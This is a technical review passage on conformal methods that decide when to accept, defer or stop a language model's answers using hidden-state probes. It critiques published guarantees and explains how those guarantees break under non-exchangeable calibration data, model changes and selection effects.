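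In large batches, the false discovery rate is close to the error among accepted answers, but in small ones the two can differ greatly. Bai and Jin note that for a batch of one, the false discovery rate equals the joint error. Applying conformal selection to each question as it arrives therefore gives only the joint-error limit. If every answer is wrong, the error among accepted answers is 100% at any cutoff, but the false discovery rate stays within 10% if the procedure accepts nothing in at least 90% of batches. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) cite this case as a reason for controlling the false discovery rate.

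Gui and colleagues applied conformal selection to language model outputs and found that 500 labelled TriviaQA questions were enough to select a large share of the right answers. They used 150 of these questions for calibration and the rest for tuning and training. A small calibration set prevents the procedure from accepting only a small fraction of a batch, because with *n* calibration answers no p-value can be below 1/(*n* + 1). With 150 calibration answers and alpha = 0.05, it must accept at least 13% of the batch or none of it.

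### Error among accepted answers, one question at a time

Many systems have to decide on each answer as it arrives, so they need a fixed cutoff. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts with a list of cutoffs that the operator chooses without looking at the calibration results. For each cutoff, it tests the hypothesis that the error among accepted answers is above alpha.

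In the example, the cutoff from the false-acceptance rule accepts 449 calibration answers, 29 of them wrong. If the true error rate among accepted answers were 10%, the probability of seeing 29 or fewer wrong answers would be 0.0055. That would be convincing for a single cutoff fixed in advance, but testing several cutoffs requires a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of cutoffs. With 100 cutoffs and δ = 0.05, the probability must be at most 0.0005, so this cutoff fails.

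Fixed sequence testing avoids the division. It tests the cutoffs in an order chosen in advance, usually from high to low, compares each p-value with the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad cutoff only if it certifies the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The cutoff in the example, with its p-value of 0.0055, passes if all the cutoffs before it passed.

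The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the error rate among accepted answers is at most alpha at every certified cutoff, so the operator can use the lowest one. The proof requires independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability. A cutoff also can't be certified if it accepts too few calibration answers. At alpha = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a cutoff that accepts fewer than 29 fails even if all of them are right, and at alpha = 0.01 the minimum is 299. A sequence of tests that began at the highest scores would therefore stop at once. In an image-classification experiment, Learn then Test left out cutoffs that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images.

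*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same idea to language model answers, but expresses it through upper confidence bounds. For 29 wrong answers out of 449, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence is 8.7%, while the simpler Hoeffding bound is 12.2%, too high to certify a 10% limit. The paper's theorem divides δ across a fixed list of cutoffs, but its pseudocode checks every observed score at the full δ, which the theorem doesn't cover.

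Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses the obvious search, which takes the lowest cutoff whose observed error among accepted calibration answers meets the target. The result is an average guarantee with a correction for how unstable the cutoff is:

P(accepted and wrong) ≤ alpha × P(accepted) + 2 × max(alpha, 1 − alpha) × E[*K*]/(*n* + 1).

Here *K* is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the cutoff moves when one answer is removed, and E[*K*] is its average. Dividing both sides by the acceptance rate gives a limit on the error among accepted answers. With 1,000 calibration answers, an acceptance rate of 55% and E[*K*] = 5, the correction adds about 1.6 percentage points to a 10% target. *K* tends to be small when the probe ranks answers well, but it can be large when the error rate stays close to alpha over a long stretch of the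 ranking. The operator has to estimate E[*K*] by resampling the calibration data, so the correction is also an estimate.

### Which limit to use

The table shows the results for the example when each limit in turn is set to 10%. The numbers of right answers are assumptions, chosen to be consistent with a single probe. The row for error among accepted answers uses conformal selection.

| Limit set to 10% | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | False-acceptance rate | Joint error | Error among accepted answers |
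|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate | 29 of 300 | 420 of 700 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| Error among accepted answers | 54 of 300 | 500 of 700 | 18.0% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Joint error | 99 of 300 | 600 of 700 | 33.0% | 9.9% | 14.2% |

The joint-error limit is the loosest of the three at any given alpha. Which of the other two is stricter depends on how many answers are wrong. The false-acceptance limit is stricter when 30% are wrong. When 70% are wrong, the same false-acceptance cutoff leaves 28% of accepted answers wrong, and limiting the error among accepted answers would require a higher cutoff.

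People who see only accepted answers and rely on them need a limit on the error among those answers. Gui and colleagues give the example of doctors who receive machine-written radiology reports that the system has selected as trustworthy.

Limiting joint error suits an operator who can tolerate a fixed number of mistakes. With 10,000 questions a day and alpha = 0.01, the system accepts at most 100 wrong answers a day on average. Bai and Jin warn that a rule can meet such a limit while accepting a few very risky answers. For example, it could accept 2% of answers, half of which are wrong.

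A limit on the false-acceptance rate is useful when the share of wrong answers is unknown or likely to change, as long as wrong answers score as they did in calibration. The operator still needs to estimate the share of wrong answers and the fraction of right answers that are accepted to know how far to trust an accepted answer.

A system that accepts nothing satisfies all three limits, so meeting them doesn't show that a probe is useful. If the scores in the example were random, the false-acceptance rule would accept 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 30% would be wrong, the same as without a probe. Conformal selection would accept almost nothing, because its estimate would stay near 30% at nearly every cutoff.

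The acceptance rate also depends on the language model. Gui and colleagues tested two models on TriviaQA with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. The procedure accepted about half of the right answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which got about a quarter of the questions wrong, but almost no answers from OPT-13B, which got about half wrong.

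## Experiments with calibration and test questions from the same source

If researchers randomly split one pool of questions into calibration and test sets, the two sets are exchangeable. A rule with a valid proof must then meet its limit, apart from chance variation. The experiment still shows how many answers the rule accepts, and can reveal that the proof doesn't cover a rule. Several published rules based on hidden states have a different guarantee from the one users might expect.

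### Predicting a model's answer before it reasons

Ashok and May use probes to save computation. Language models often answer better when they write out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting), but every extra token requires another pass through the model. The probe takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and predicts which answer the model would give after reasoning. If the probe's highest class probability reaches a threshold, the system returns the predicted answer without generating any text. Otherwise, the model reasons and answers as usual.

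The experiments used 27 text-classification datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxicity and fact verification. Inference took 65% less computation on average, and 4.7% less on the dataset with the smallest saving. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average. The largest drop on any dataset was 1.34 points according to the main text and 1.4% according to the abstract.

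Accuracy can rise when the probe mispredicts the model's answer, because that answer may be wrong. Ashok and May found that the probe tends to mispredict on the same questions that the model gets wrong, so some mispredictions replace one wrong answer with another, and others replace a wrong answer with the right one. The possible loss of accuracy is also limited, because on the multiple-choice datasets the probe made a prediction for only 37% of questions on average. If 10% of those predictions differ from the model's answer, accuracy can fall by at most 3.7 points.

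How often the system defers varies widely with the task. When the probe predicted whether the model would refuse a request, it was confident on 83% of prompts in a dataset of jailbreak attempts and harmless requests. When it predicted whether the model would decline to answer, it was confident on only 15% of a dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. For predicting whether the model would give a low-confidence answer, the figure was around 4%.

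None of these results extend to correctness probes, since the same kind of probe failed to predict wrong multiple-choice answers. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can only detect what the model already represents, and that recognising a wrong answer takes knowledge the model lacks. No threshold makes such a probe useful, because answers that score above any cutoff are right about as often as the rest.

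For the multiple-choice and sentiment datasets, Ashok and May also trained and calibrated on every dataset except the one they tested on. Inference cost fell by 81% on average, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The reduction in inference cost is larger than in the matched tests, but it comes from deferring less often, so it isn't reassuring. The averages for the matched and unmatched tests cover different collections of datasets and aren't strictly comparable, but thresholds that are too low for the new dataset would be expected to produce both a larger reduction in inference cost and a larger loss of accuracy.

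### Why the quoted guarantee does not cover the 90% rule

Ashok and May quote the split conformal theorem, but they use the lowest threshold at which 90% of the accepted validation predictions are correct instead of the theorem's quantile. If no threshold qualifies, the system defers on every question. Their rule targets the error rate among accepted predictions, while the theorem limits how often the label set misses the true label across all questions.

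The two thresholds can be far apart. For the well-calibrated probe from the earlier table, which has two labels and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, split conformal prediction at alpha = 0.1 gives a single label to 63% of answers, and 15.8% of those labels are wrong. Because the probe is well calibrated, a prediction with probability *c* is right with probability *c*, so predictions with probabilities between *q* and 1 are right (1 + *q*)/2 of the time. The 90% rule therefore sets *q* = 0.8. The system then makes predictions for 40% of answers, and 10% of those predictions are wrong.

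So the 90% rule is stricter here and targets a quantity that matters more to most users, but it lacks a proof. This is easy to miss in the paper because alpha is the error level in the quoted theorem but the required accuracy in the threshold search. With alpha = 0.9, the theorem would guarantee only 10% coverage.

The missing proof matters less with a large validation set, where a bad threshold is less likely to pass by luck. But accuracy fell short in some experiments. In a test of whether the model's output would follow a required JSON format, the system deferred completely on one of three datasets, and on the other two, agreement with the model's actual behaviour was as low as 84%. Learn then Test would provide the missing guarantee but would require a higher threshold.

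*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with a similar gap that is harder to spot. Its score combines the model's token probabilities with three measurements of its activations: how much the MLP (a block in each layer that researchers associate with stored facts) contributes to the hidden state, how far the hidden state rotates from step to step, and how closely it lines up with typical hidden states from right and wrong answers. On six datasets with Gemma 3 4B, the score reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based on token probabilities alone.

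Their guarantee holds only for how often the system answers. The threshold is a quantile of the uncertainty scores of all calibration answers, right or wrong, so the correctness labels don't affect it. The operator therefore chooses an acceptance rate, and the usual rank argument shows that the system will accept new answers at about that rate.

To bound the probability that an accepted answer is right, Xu and colleagues apply Bayes' rule:

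P(right | accepted) = P(accepted | right) × P(right) / P(accepted).

For P(right), they use the share of calibration answers that were right, as if it were the true probability. Their formula then gives a bound just below the observed share of right answers among accepted calibration answers. The bound is therefore an estimate with a tiny correction, and the true probability will be lower than the bound for nearly half of calibration sets. Their experiments can't reveal this problem because they average over 1,000 random splits, so splits that fall short are offset by splits that do better. On average, 75% of accepted answers were right, but this is a measured result, and the operator can't request a higher figure and have the method guarantee it.

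### Certified thresholds for stopping a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often keep checking their work long after they have reached an answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues used probes to decide when to stop the reasoning, and set the stopping threshold with Learn then Test (*Thought calibration*, 2025). They studied QwQ 32B and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, one based on Qwen 2.5 32B and the other on Llama 3.3 70B. They divided the reasoning into steps, averaged the last-layer hidden states within each step, and fitted linear probes to these averages.

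One probe predicts whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped reasoning now. A second, the consistency probe, predicts whether that answer would match the one it would give after full reasoning. A third estimates whether the reasoning has stopped producing anything new.

The experiments used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics and science questions, with 500 for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. The probes cut the number of reasoning tokens by more than half for all three models, and by as much as 60%, with little effect on accuracy.

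It is less clear whether the risk limits held. Wu and colleagues set limits from 5% to 50% and plot the realised risk without tabulating it. They describe the consistency and novelty probes as well calibrated at limits below 10% and more variable above that. The correctness probe was overconfident, especially at strict limits. Fifty test questions are too few to show whether the limits held. A rule with a true error rate of 10%, twice a 5% limit, would still have an 11% chance of making two or fewer errors in 50 questions.

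Under exchangeability, a poor probe should reduce the savings without causing the limit to be exceeded, so the correctness probe's failure needs an explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that the test set includes problems the model never solves, whereas it can eventually answer all the calibration questions. If so, the two sets were not exchangeable, even though both came from s1K-1.1. Wu and colleagues also split the dataset without shuffling it first.

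Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee would apply to the average loss, where the loss for each question is the distance between the probe score and the label, and not to the share of answers that early stopping changes. For example, if the probe gives 0.9 and the answer is consistent, the loss is 0.1. A limit on the average loss can still limit the share of changed answers indirectly. If the system stops only at scores of at least 0.8, every changed answer contributes a loss of at least 0.8, so a 5% limit on the average loss allows at most 6.25% of answers to change.

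Wu and colleagues' test has two weaknesses. It is a binomial test, which is exact only when each loss is 0 or 1. It also uses the same number for the risk limit and the allowed probability of failure, so a 50% risk limit comes with only 50% confidence.

They then applied the probes for the Qwen-based model to three other benchmarks: AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. The savings shrank to 20% at most. The consistency probe generally stayed within its limits, but the correctness probe again did not. No theorem applies to either result, because the calibration questions still came from s1K-1.1.

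In a later comparison, *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) built a stopping rule on the same idea, with a linear probe on one layer of Qwen3-8B. Their loss is 1 if the early answer is wrong and full reasoning would have given the right one, and 0 otherwise. With risk limited to 5% at 95% confidence, the realised risk, averaged over 50 random splits, was 2.2% on MATH-500 and 3.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

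These numbers are close to those expected from the binomial test. To certify a 5% limit, the test allows at most 6 losses among the 250 calibration questions from MATH-500 (2.4%) and at most 16 among the 500 from MMLU-Pro (3.2%). The realised risk is below the limit mostly because 95% confidence with a few hundred labels requires a margin.

Dong and colleagues compared the hidden-state rule with a fixed budget, which stops every question after the same number of tokens, and certified both in the same way. The hidden-state rule saved slightly more tokens on MATH-500 (14.1% versus 13.7%) but fewer on MMLU-Pro (18.9% versus 31.1%). Qwen3-8B gets about a quarter of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong even with full reasoning. Cutting those short can't lose a right answer, so a fixed budget saves tokens on them without adding risk.

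The probe was also weak, with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. A learned rule that interrupts the model and uses features of its provisional answers saved 25.2% and 26.0%. Wu and colleagues had found their probes at least as efficient as fixed budgets, and Dong and colleagues did not reproduce that system, so a better probe might still perform better. Dong and colleagues also describe Conformal Thinking (2026), a related method that chooses among several signals, including a hidden-state probe. In that method, no single signal was the most efficient at every risk level.

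### False-acceptance limits in question answering

FactTest limits the false-acceptance rate by calibrating on wrong answers only. In the main experiments, Nie and colleagues used scores based on how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. These scores don't use hidden states, but the results still show how the calibration step behaves when test and calibration questions come from the same source. The experiments covered four datasets and models of 3 to 13 billion parameters.

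With a 5% limit, the measured false-acceptance rate was above 5% in 10 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and score. The highest rate was 6.9%, on WiCE, a dataset about whether evidence supports a claim. There, 18 of about 259 wrong answers were accepted, which could easily happen by chance.

Chance is unlikely to explain the results on FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset. With a 10% limit and scores based on semantic entropy (how widely the meanings of the sampled answers vary), the measured rate exceeded the limit in seven of nine cases and reached 11.4% for one model. That model's test set contains nearly 6,800 wrong answers, so the measured rate has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points. Nie and colleagues used an existing split of FEVER into training and test questions, and a small difference between the two parts may be the cause.

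Two further experiments use hidden states. In the first, a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) takes as input the hidden states of the question and answer, together with statistics of the answer's token probabilities. The table compares it with semantic entropy on ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, at a 5% limit.

| Model | Score | False-acceptance rate | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
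|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Semantic entropy | 5% | 15% | 67% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Hidden states | 4% | 65% | 85% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Semantic entropy | 4% | 13% | 65% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Hidden states | 3% | 56% | 90% |
| OpenLLaMA-13B | Semantic entropy | 3% | 13% | 73% |
| OpenLLaMA-13B | Hidden states | 4% | 58% | 88% |

The hidden-state score accepts at least four times as many correct answers under the same limit. However, the published figures are slightly inconsistent. OpenLLaMA-3B answers 36.7% of the ParaRel questions correctly. Accepting 65% of its correct answers and 4% of its wrong ones would make about 90% of accepted answers correct, but the reported share is 85%. If the 85% is accurate, the false-acceptance rate was about 6.6%, which is above the limit. The other two models show smaller discrepancies in the same direction.

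The second experiment uses SAPLMA, an earlier classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Nie and colleagues trained it on half of each dataset's training questions and calibrated on the other half. On ParaRel, 85% to 89% of accepted answers were right. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several documents, only 32% of the answers accepted from OpenLLaMA-3B were right, compared with 26% of all its answers. If SAPLMA accepted the full 5% of wrong answers, it accepted only about 7% of right ones. With 15 sampled answers per question, 53% to 55% of the answers accepted using the sampling-based scores were right.

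Nie and colleagues also tried ordinary conformal label sets, which often led the system to reject every question. They attribute this to the requirement to cover both right and wrong answers, but the scale of their score is enough to explain it. The score is a negated entropy, so it is at most zero, and the logistic function maps it to a number no greater than 0.5. This number is the nonconformity of "wrong", and one minus this number, which is at least 0.5, is the nonconformity of "correct". At alpha = 0.05, the threshold is therefore at least 0.5 if clearly more than 5% of calibration answers are right. "Wrong" then stays in every label set, so the system accepts nothing. Refitting the scores as probabilities on separate labelled questions would remove this artefact.

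### What a random split can detect

If questions are split randomly into calibration and test sets, an error rate far above the proved limit means that something is wrong with the procedure. The threshold formula may be wrong, or the probe may have been fitted to calibration questions. Detecting such a fault takes a large test set or many repeated splits. But repeated splits reuse the same questions, and Dong and colleagues note that the spread over their 50 splits is not a confidence interval for a new sample of questions.

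The proofs limit the error rate but don't determine the acceptance rate, which has to be measured in experiments. It depends on the combination of probe, language model and dataset, as the difference between ParaRel and HotpotQA shows. An operator therefore learns little from a high acceptance rate on someone else's benchmark and needs to measure the rate on their own questions.

Random splitting also gives the test set the same mix of topics, formats and phrasings as the calibration set, so a probe can rely on patterns in that mix and still pass. For example, if a model gets most questions about birthplaces right and most about employers wrong, a probe that recognises only the type of question could rank answers well on both sets. Both this probe and one that detects errors within each type would meet their limits on a random split, so the test could not be used to distinguish them.

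## Why the proof fails when questions are not exchangeable

The coverage proof uses exchangeability in one step, to show that the nonconformity score *r* of the test answer's true label is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks. If the test questions come from a different population, some ranks are more likely than others, and the proof no longer guarantees a minimum coverage. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every calibration score is 0 and every test score is 1. If the calibration set is large enough for the threshold to be finite, the threshold is 0 and coverage is zero, whatever alpha the user chose.

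### Coverage at a fixed threshold

A label set contains the true label exactly when *r* ≤ *q*. For a given calibration set, *q* is a fixed number, so

coverage = F_test(*q*),

where F_test(*q*) is the share of the test population whose true labels have nonconformity scores of *q* or less. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, write coverage in this form and then average over calibration sets.

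Split conformal prediction picks *q* so that F_cal(*q*), the share of the calibration population with nonconformity scores at most *q*, is about 1 − alpha. Coverage on test questions is F_test(*q*), the same share in the test population. If the two populations are the same, F_test(*q*) is also about 1 − alpha. If they differ, we can't determine F_test(*q*) from the calibration data alone. Collecting more calibration questions improves the estimate of F_cal(*q*) but doesn't reduce the gap between F_cal(*q*) and F_test(*q*).

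The same reasoning applies to the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers in the test population that score above a fixed cutoff.

### A new topic where wrong answers score higher

Suppose that wrong answers in the calibration population have scores before the logistic function, *w*·*u* + *b*, that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A cutoff of 1.28, equivalent to a probe score of 0.78, lets 10% of them through. If wrong answers on a new topic have a mean of 0.8 and the same standard deviation, the cutoff is only 0.48 standard deviations above their mean, so about 32% pass.

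A high-confidence rule doesn't prevent this failure, because its 95% confidence accounts only for random variation in the calibration set, not for a change of topic. With 300 wrong calibration answers, FactTest's stricter cutoff would be near 1.45, and about 26% of wrong answers on the new topic would still pass.

In the earlier example with 300 wrong answers out of 1,000, about 30 wrong answers passed at a 10% false-acceptance rate, along with 420 right ones, so about 7% of accepted answers were wrong. If the new topic also has 300 wrong answers out of 1,000 and 420 right ones still pass, about 95 wrong answers pass and 18% of accepted answers are wrong.

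Conformal selection would not detect the problem. Its estimate of the number of wrong answers above the cutoff comes from the calibration set and stays at 30, while the number of batch answers there has risen from 450 to 515. The estimated error therefore falls from 6.7% to 5.8% while the real error almost triples. Because the estimate fell, the procedure would lower the cutoff further.

### Limits based on total variation distance

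The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For N(0, 1) and N(0.8, 1), the difference is largest for the event that a score is above 0.4, halfway between the means. This event has a probability of 34.5% under the first distribution and 65.5% under the second, so the distance is about 0.31.

If *d* is the distance between the score distributions, the error can exceed alpha by at most *d*. Correia and Louizos derive this directly from the definition, and *C-GRPO* (2026) uses a short coupling argument. One can pair each test item with an item from the calibration population so that the two differ with probability *d*. The conformal limit holds for the paired item, so the test item's error probability is at most alpha + *d*. *C-GRPO* presents the result as a theorem about covariate shift, but the argument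 works for any change in the population.

In the example, the limit is 10% + 31% = 41%, and the actual rate is 32%. The limit is higher because the distance is the largest gap at any cutoff, which is 31 percentage points at 0.4, while the gap at 1.28 is only 22 points.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general limit. For ordinary split conformal prediction, it is

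coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ)/(*n* + 1).

Here *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the full list of *n* + 1 scores and the distribution of the same list with calibration score *i* and the test score swapped. If the scores are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change their joint distribution, so every *d*ᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

A swap changes the distributions at two positions in the list, so *d*ᵢ is generally larger than *d*. If the items are independent, the original and swapped lists can match at both positions with probability (1 − *d*)², which gives *d*ᵢ ≤ 1 − (1 − *d*)² = 2*d* − *d*². Barber and colleagues often simplify this to 2*d*. The table applies each version to the example, which has 300 wrong calibration answers.

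| | False-acceptance rate on the new topic |
|---|---|
| Actual rate | 32% |
| Limit from alpha + *d* | 41% |
| General limit, exact *d*ᵢ (0.43) | 53% |
| General limit, *d*ᵢ ≤ 2*d* − *d*² | 62% |
| General limit, *d*ᵢ ≤ 2*d* | 72% |

The simple limit is therefore better for independent draws from one calibration population and one test population. The general limit is useful because it also covers items that depend on each other and calibration items from several populations. Suppose 200 of the 300 wrong calibration answers come from the new topic and 100 from the old one. Only the 100 old answers contribute to the sum, so the general limit falls from 62% to 27%. The actual rate would be about 14%, because the mixed calibration set raises the cutoff to about 1.9.

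Both limits add a term to alpha instead of multiplying it, which matters when the target is strict. At alpha = 0.01, a distance of 0.05 raises the simple limit to 6%, six times the target.

### Why these limits need test labels

The distances compare nonconformity scores of true labels, so computing them requires labelled answers from the test population, as Lin and colleagues point out for the general limit. Without labels, an operator sees the scores of right and wrong answers mixed together. The 515 answers above the cutoff on the new topic could include 30 wrong ones or 300, and the operator could not tell which from the scores alone.

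An operator can use unlabelled test answers to set limits on coverage. Correia and Louizos observe that a classifier gives a score to every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the smallest and the largest. For a probe with two labels, coverage must therefore be at least the share of label sets that contain both labels, and at most the share that contain at least one. The well-calibrated probe in the earlier table gave both labels to 37% of answers and one label to the rest. If the test answers produced the same pattern, the operator could conclude only that coverage was between 37% and 100%. Correia and Louizos accept that such limits may be loose, and use them mainly to choose weights for the calibration data.

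An operator could estimate the distance from a few hundred labelled answers on the new topic, but would have little reason to, because the same labels could be used to measure the false-acceptance rate directly or compute a new cutoff. The distance limits are therefore more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for certifying a deployed system. Barber and colleagues leave open whether the available data could be used to determine if coverage is likely to hold.

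### Shifts that do no harm or make the rule too strict

Scores can also fall on the new topic, which makes false acceptances rarer. If wrong answers there followed N(−0.8, 1), only about 2% would pass, and the false-acceptance limit would hold. But if right answers also scored 0.8 lower, the system would accept only 29% of them instead of 60%. Barber and colleagues prove a matching upper limit on coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − alpha by less than 1/(*n* + 1) plus the same average of swap distances. The size of these distances doesn't show whether coverage will be too high or too low.

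A shift that leaves the relevant score distribution unchanged does no harm. A linear probe's score depends on the hidden state *u* only through *w*·*u*, so moving the hidden state at right angles to *w* doesn't change the score. Suppose users switch to a more formal style, which moves every hidden state at right angles to *w* but doesn't affect which answers are right. The old and new hidden states might not overlap at all, so that the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, while the distance between the score distributions is zero. Barber and colleagues stress this advantage of measuring distances between scores instead of between whole items.

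Which distribution must stay the same between calibration and test depends on which error the rule limits. Under label shift, the share of wrong answers changes, but the distribution of scores among right answers and among wrong answers does not. The false-acceptance limit still holds, but the coverage guarantee may fail. If 90% of calibration answers are right, and the label set contains the true label for 96% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, coverage is 90%. If only half of the test answers are right, coverage drops to 66%. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a guarantee that holds separately for each label holds under any label shift.

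### New topics and topic-specific cues

If the input is the full text of the question and answer, almost any change in the mix of questions is a covariate shift, because the text normally determines whether the answer is right. Exceptions include facts that change over time and changes in the grading standard. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues) shows that weighting the calibration data can restore coverage. However, the weights require overlap between calibration and test inputs, and a new question's exact text almost never occurs in the calibration set. In practice, an operator therefore has to compute weights from a summary of the text, such as the hidden state or the probe score, and the change may not be a covariate shift in that summary.

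The simplest case is a change in the mix of topics. Suppose 6% of wrong geography answers and 46% of wrong medical answers pass the cutoff. If 90% of the wrong calibration answers are about geography and the rest are about medicine, the overall false-acceptance rate is 10%. If 90% of the wrong test answers are about medicine and the rest are about geography, the rate is 42%, although nothing has changed within either topic. This is a covariate shift if the input includes the topic, and there is overlap because both topics occur in the calibration set. If the calibration set had no medical questions, this would still be a covariate shift, but we could not learn how medical answers score by reweighting geography questions.

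*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) studies a conformal filter that removes doubtful claims from a model's response. Even after filtering, responses were less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. A deployed system could therefore miss its target if its users ask about more obscure subjects than those in the calibration set, even if the list of topics stays the same.

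A probe may also rely on a cue that indicates correctness on only one topic. Suppose a probe gives high scores to answers that contain an exact year. In history, 90% of the accepted answers with a year are right, but in sports only 50% are. The same probe score now corresponds to a different probability of being right, so this is not a covariate shift when the probe score is the input.

This case is especially hard to detect because, if years are equally common in both topics, the probe scores could have the same distribution before and after the change. An operator monitoring the scores would then see nothing unusual, and weights based on them would all equal 1, even though the error among accepted answers would rise from 10% to 50%. Adding the topic to the input would turn the problem back into a covariate shift, but weighting could help only if the calibration set contained sports questions.

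### A changed model, quantization or temperature

The questions can stay the same while the system that scores them changes. Operators often quantize a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory, so the same text produces slightly different hidden states. If quantization added 0.3 to every wrong answer's score in the N(0, 1) example, about 16% of them would pass the old cutoff instead of 10%. Replacing or fine-tuning the model can have a much larger effect.

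If the model changes after calibration, the score function changes too, even if the new model gives exactly the same answers. This is not a covariate shift in the text, and reweighting the old calibration scores doesn't turn them into scores from the new model. Doula and Mühlhäuser call this inference-time model shift and found that it can lower coverage substantially or even raise it. They used scores from the model's output probabilities, not from a trained probe.

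Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, changes the output probabilities but not the hidden state for a given text. If a probe reads the hidden state before the answer, a change in temperature leaves each question's score the same but may change its label. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time at a low temperature might do so only 60% of the time at a higher one. This is not a covariate shift, because the relation between input and correctness has changed. If a probe reads the hidden state after the answer, a higher temperature changes which answers occur, which is a covariate shift when the input is the question and answer together.

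If the operator knows the new configuration, they can run the calibration questions through it and compute a new threshold. Fixed statements keep their labels, but new answers from the model need new ones. If the configuration may vary unpredictably, Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that the operator can calibrate under each one and use the largest threshold. Coverage then holds under every configuration, because a larger threshold can only add labels to a set. The corresponding acceptance rule uses the highest cutoff, so it can accept far fewer answers. Pooling the calibration data from all configurations is less strict, but it guarantees only average coverage, and only if deployment uses the configurations in the same proportions.

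### Calibration questions that helped build the probe

Exchangeability can fail even when all the questions come from one source, if the operator calibrates on the probe's training questions. Suppose training lowers the scores of wrong answers to those questions by 0.5 on average, from N(0, 1) to N(−0.5, 1). The cutoff drops to 0.78, and 22% of wrong answers to new questions pass. If training lowered the scores by 3, which is possible for a probe with more weights than training examples, 96% would pass.

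The calibration items influenced the score function and the test item did not, so swapping a calibration item with the test item would change the probe. This breaks exchangeability without a covariate shift, because both items come from the same population. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that full conformal prediction avoids the problem because it also includes the test item in training.

Using the calibration questions to choose a layer usually does less damage, since the choice is among a few dozen probes instead of all possible weights. An operator can account for this choice with a high-confidence rule. If the rule fails with probability at most δ for any one layer, the chance that it fails for at least one of 36 layers is at most 36δ. Setting δ to 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, lets the operator choose any layer with 95% confidence overall, provided the 36 probes were trained on other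 questions.

### Many statements from a few templates

Researchers often build data for truth probes by filling in templates, such as "The city of ___ is in ___". Suppose 1,000 false calibration statements come from five templates, 200 from each, and statements from the same template get almost the same score. The false-acceptance rule at alpha = 0.1 sets the cutoff at the 901st smallest score, which comes from the highest-scoring template.

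Even if a sixth template is drawn at random from the same population as the first five, it has a 1 in 6 chance of scoring highest. If it does, nearly all of its false statements pass, so the false-acceptance rate averages about 17% instead of 10%. The calibration set contains 1,000 statements but only five independent pieces of evidence about new templates. A rule that treated each template as one item would have an infinite cutoff at alpha = 0.1, because a finite cutoff requires at least nine templates.

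The failure here comes from dependence between statements, not from covariate shift. A random split would hide it by putting statements from every template in both the calibration and the test set. If someone picks the new template because it differs from the old ones, the population also changes. This is a covariate shift in the text, but the calibration and test distributions do not overlap.

### Answers chosen for their high scores

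Many systems generate several answers to a question and return the one with the highest score. If the same probe also decides whether to accept the answer, a cutoff calibrated on single answers is too low. Suppose each wrong answer passes with probability 0.1. If a model gives eight independent wrong answers, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57.

The best-scoring of the eight answers passes whenever any of them does, so the false-acceptance rate on such questions is 57% if the answers are independent. With 50 independent answers, it would be 99.5%. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, which lowers the rate. If all eight were identical, it would be 10%.

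Selecting the highest-scoring of eight answers causes a covariate shift when the input is the question and answer together, because selection changes which answers appear but not whether a given answer to a given question is right. When the input is the probe score alone, selection may also change how often answers with a given score are right, because whether an answer is selected depends on the other seven scores, and those can depend on how hard the question is.

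The direct fix is to apply the same selection during calibration. For each calibration question, the operator generates eight answers and labels only the one with the highest score. The selected calibration and test answers are then exchangeable if the questions are. If all the answers were wrong and independent, with scores following N(0, 1), this would raise the cutoff from 1.28 to about 2.22 and bring the false-acceptance rate back to 10%.

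## Experiments with mismatched calibration and test conditions

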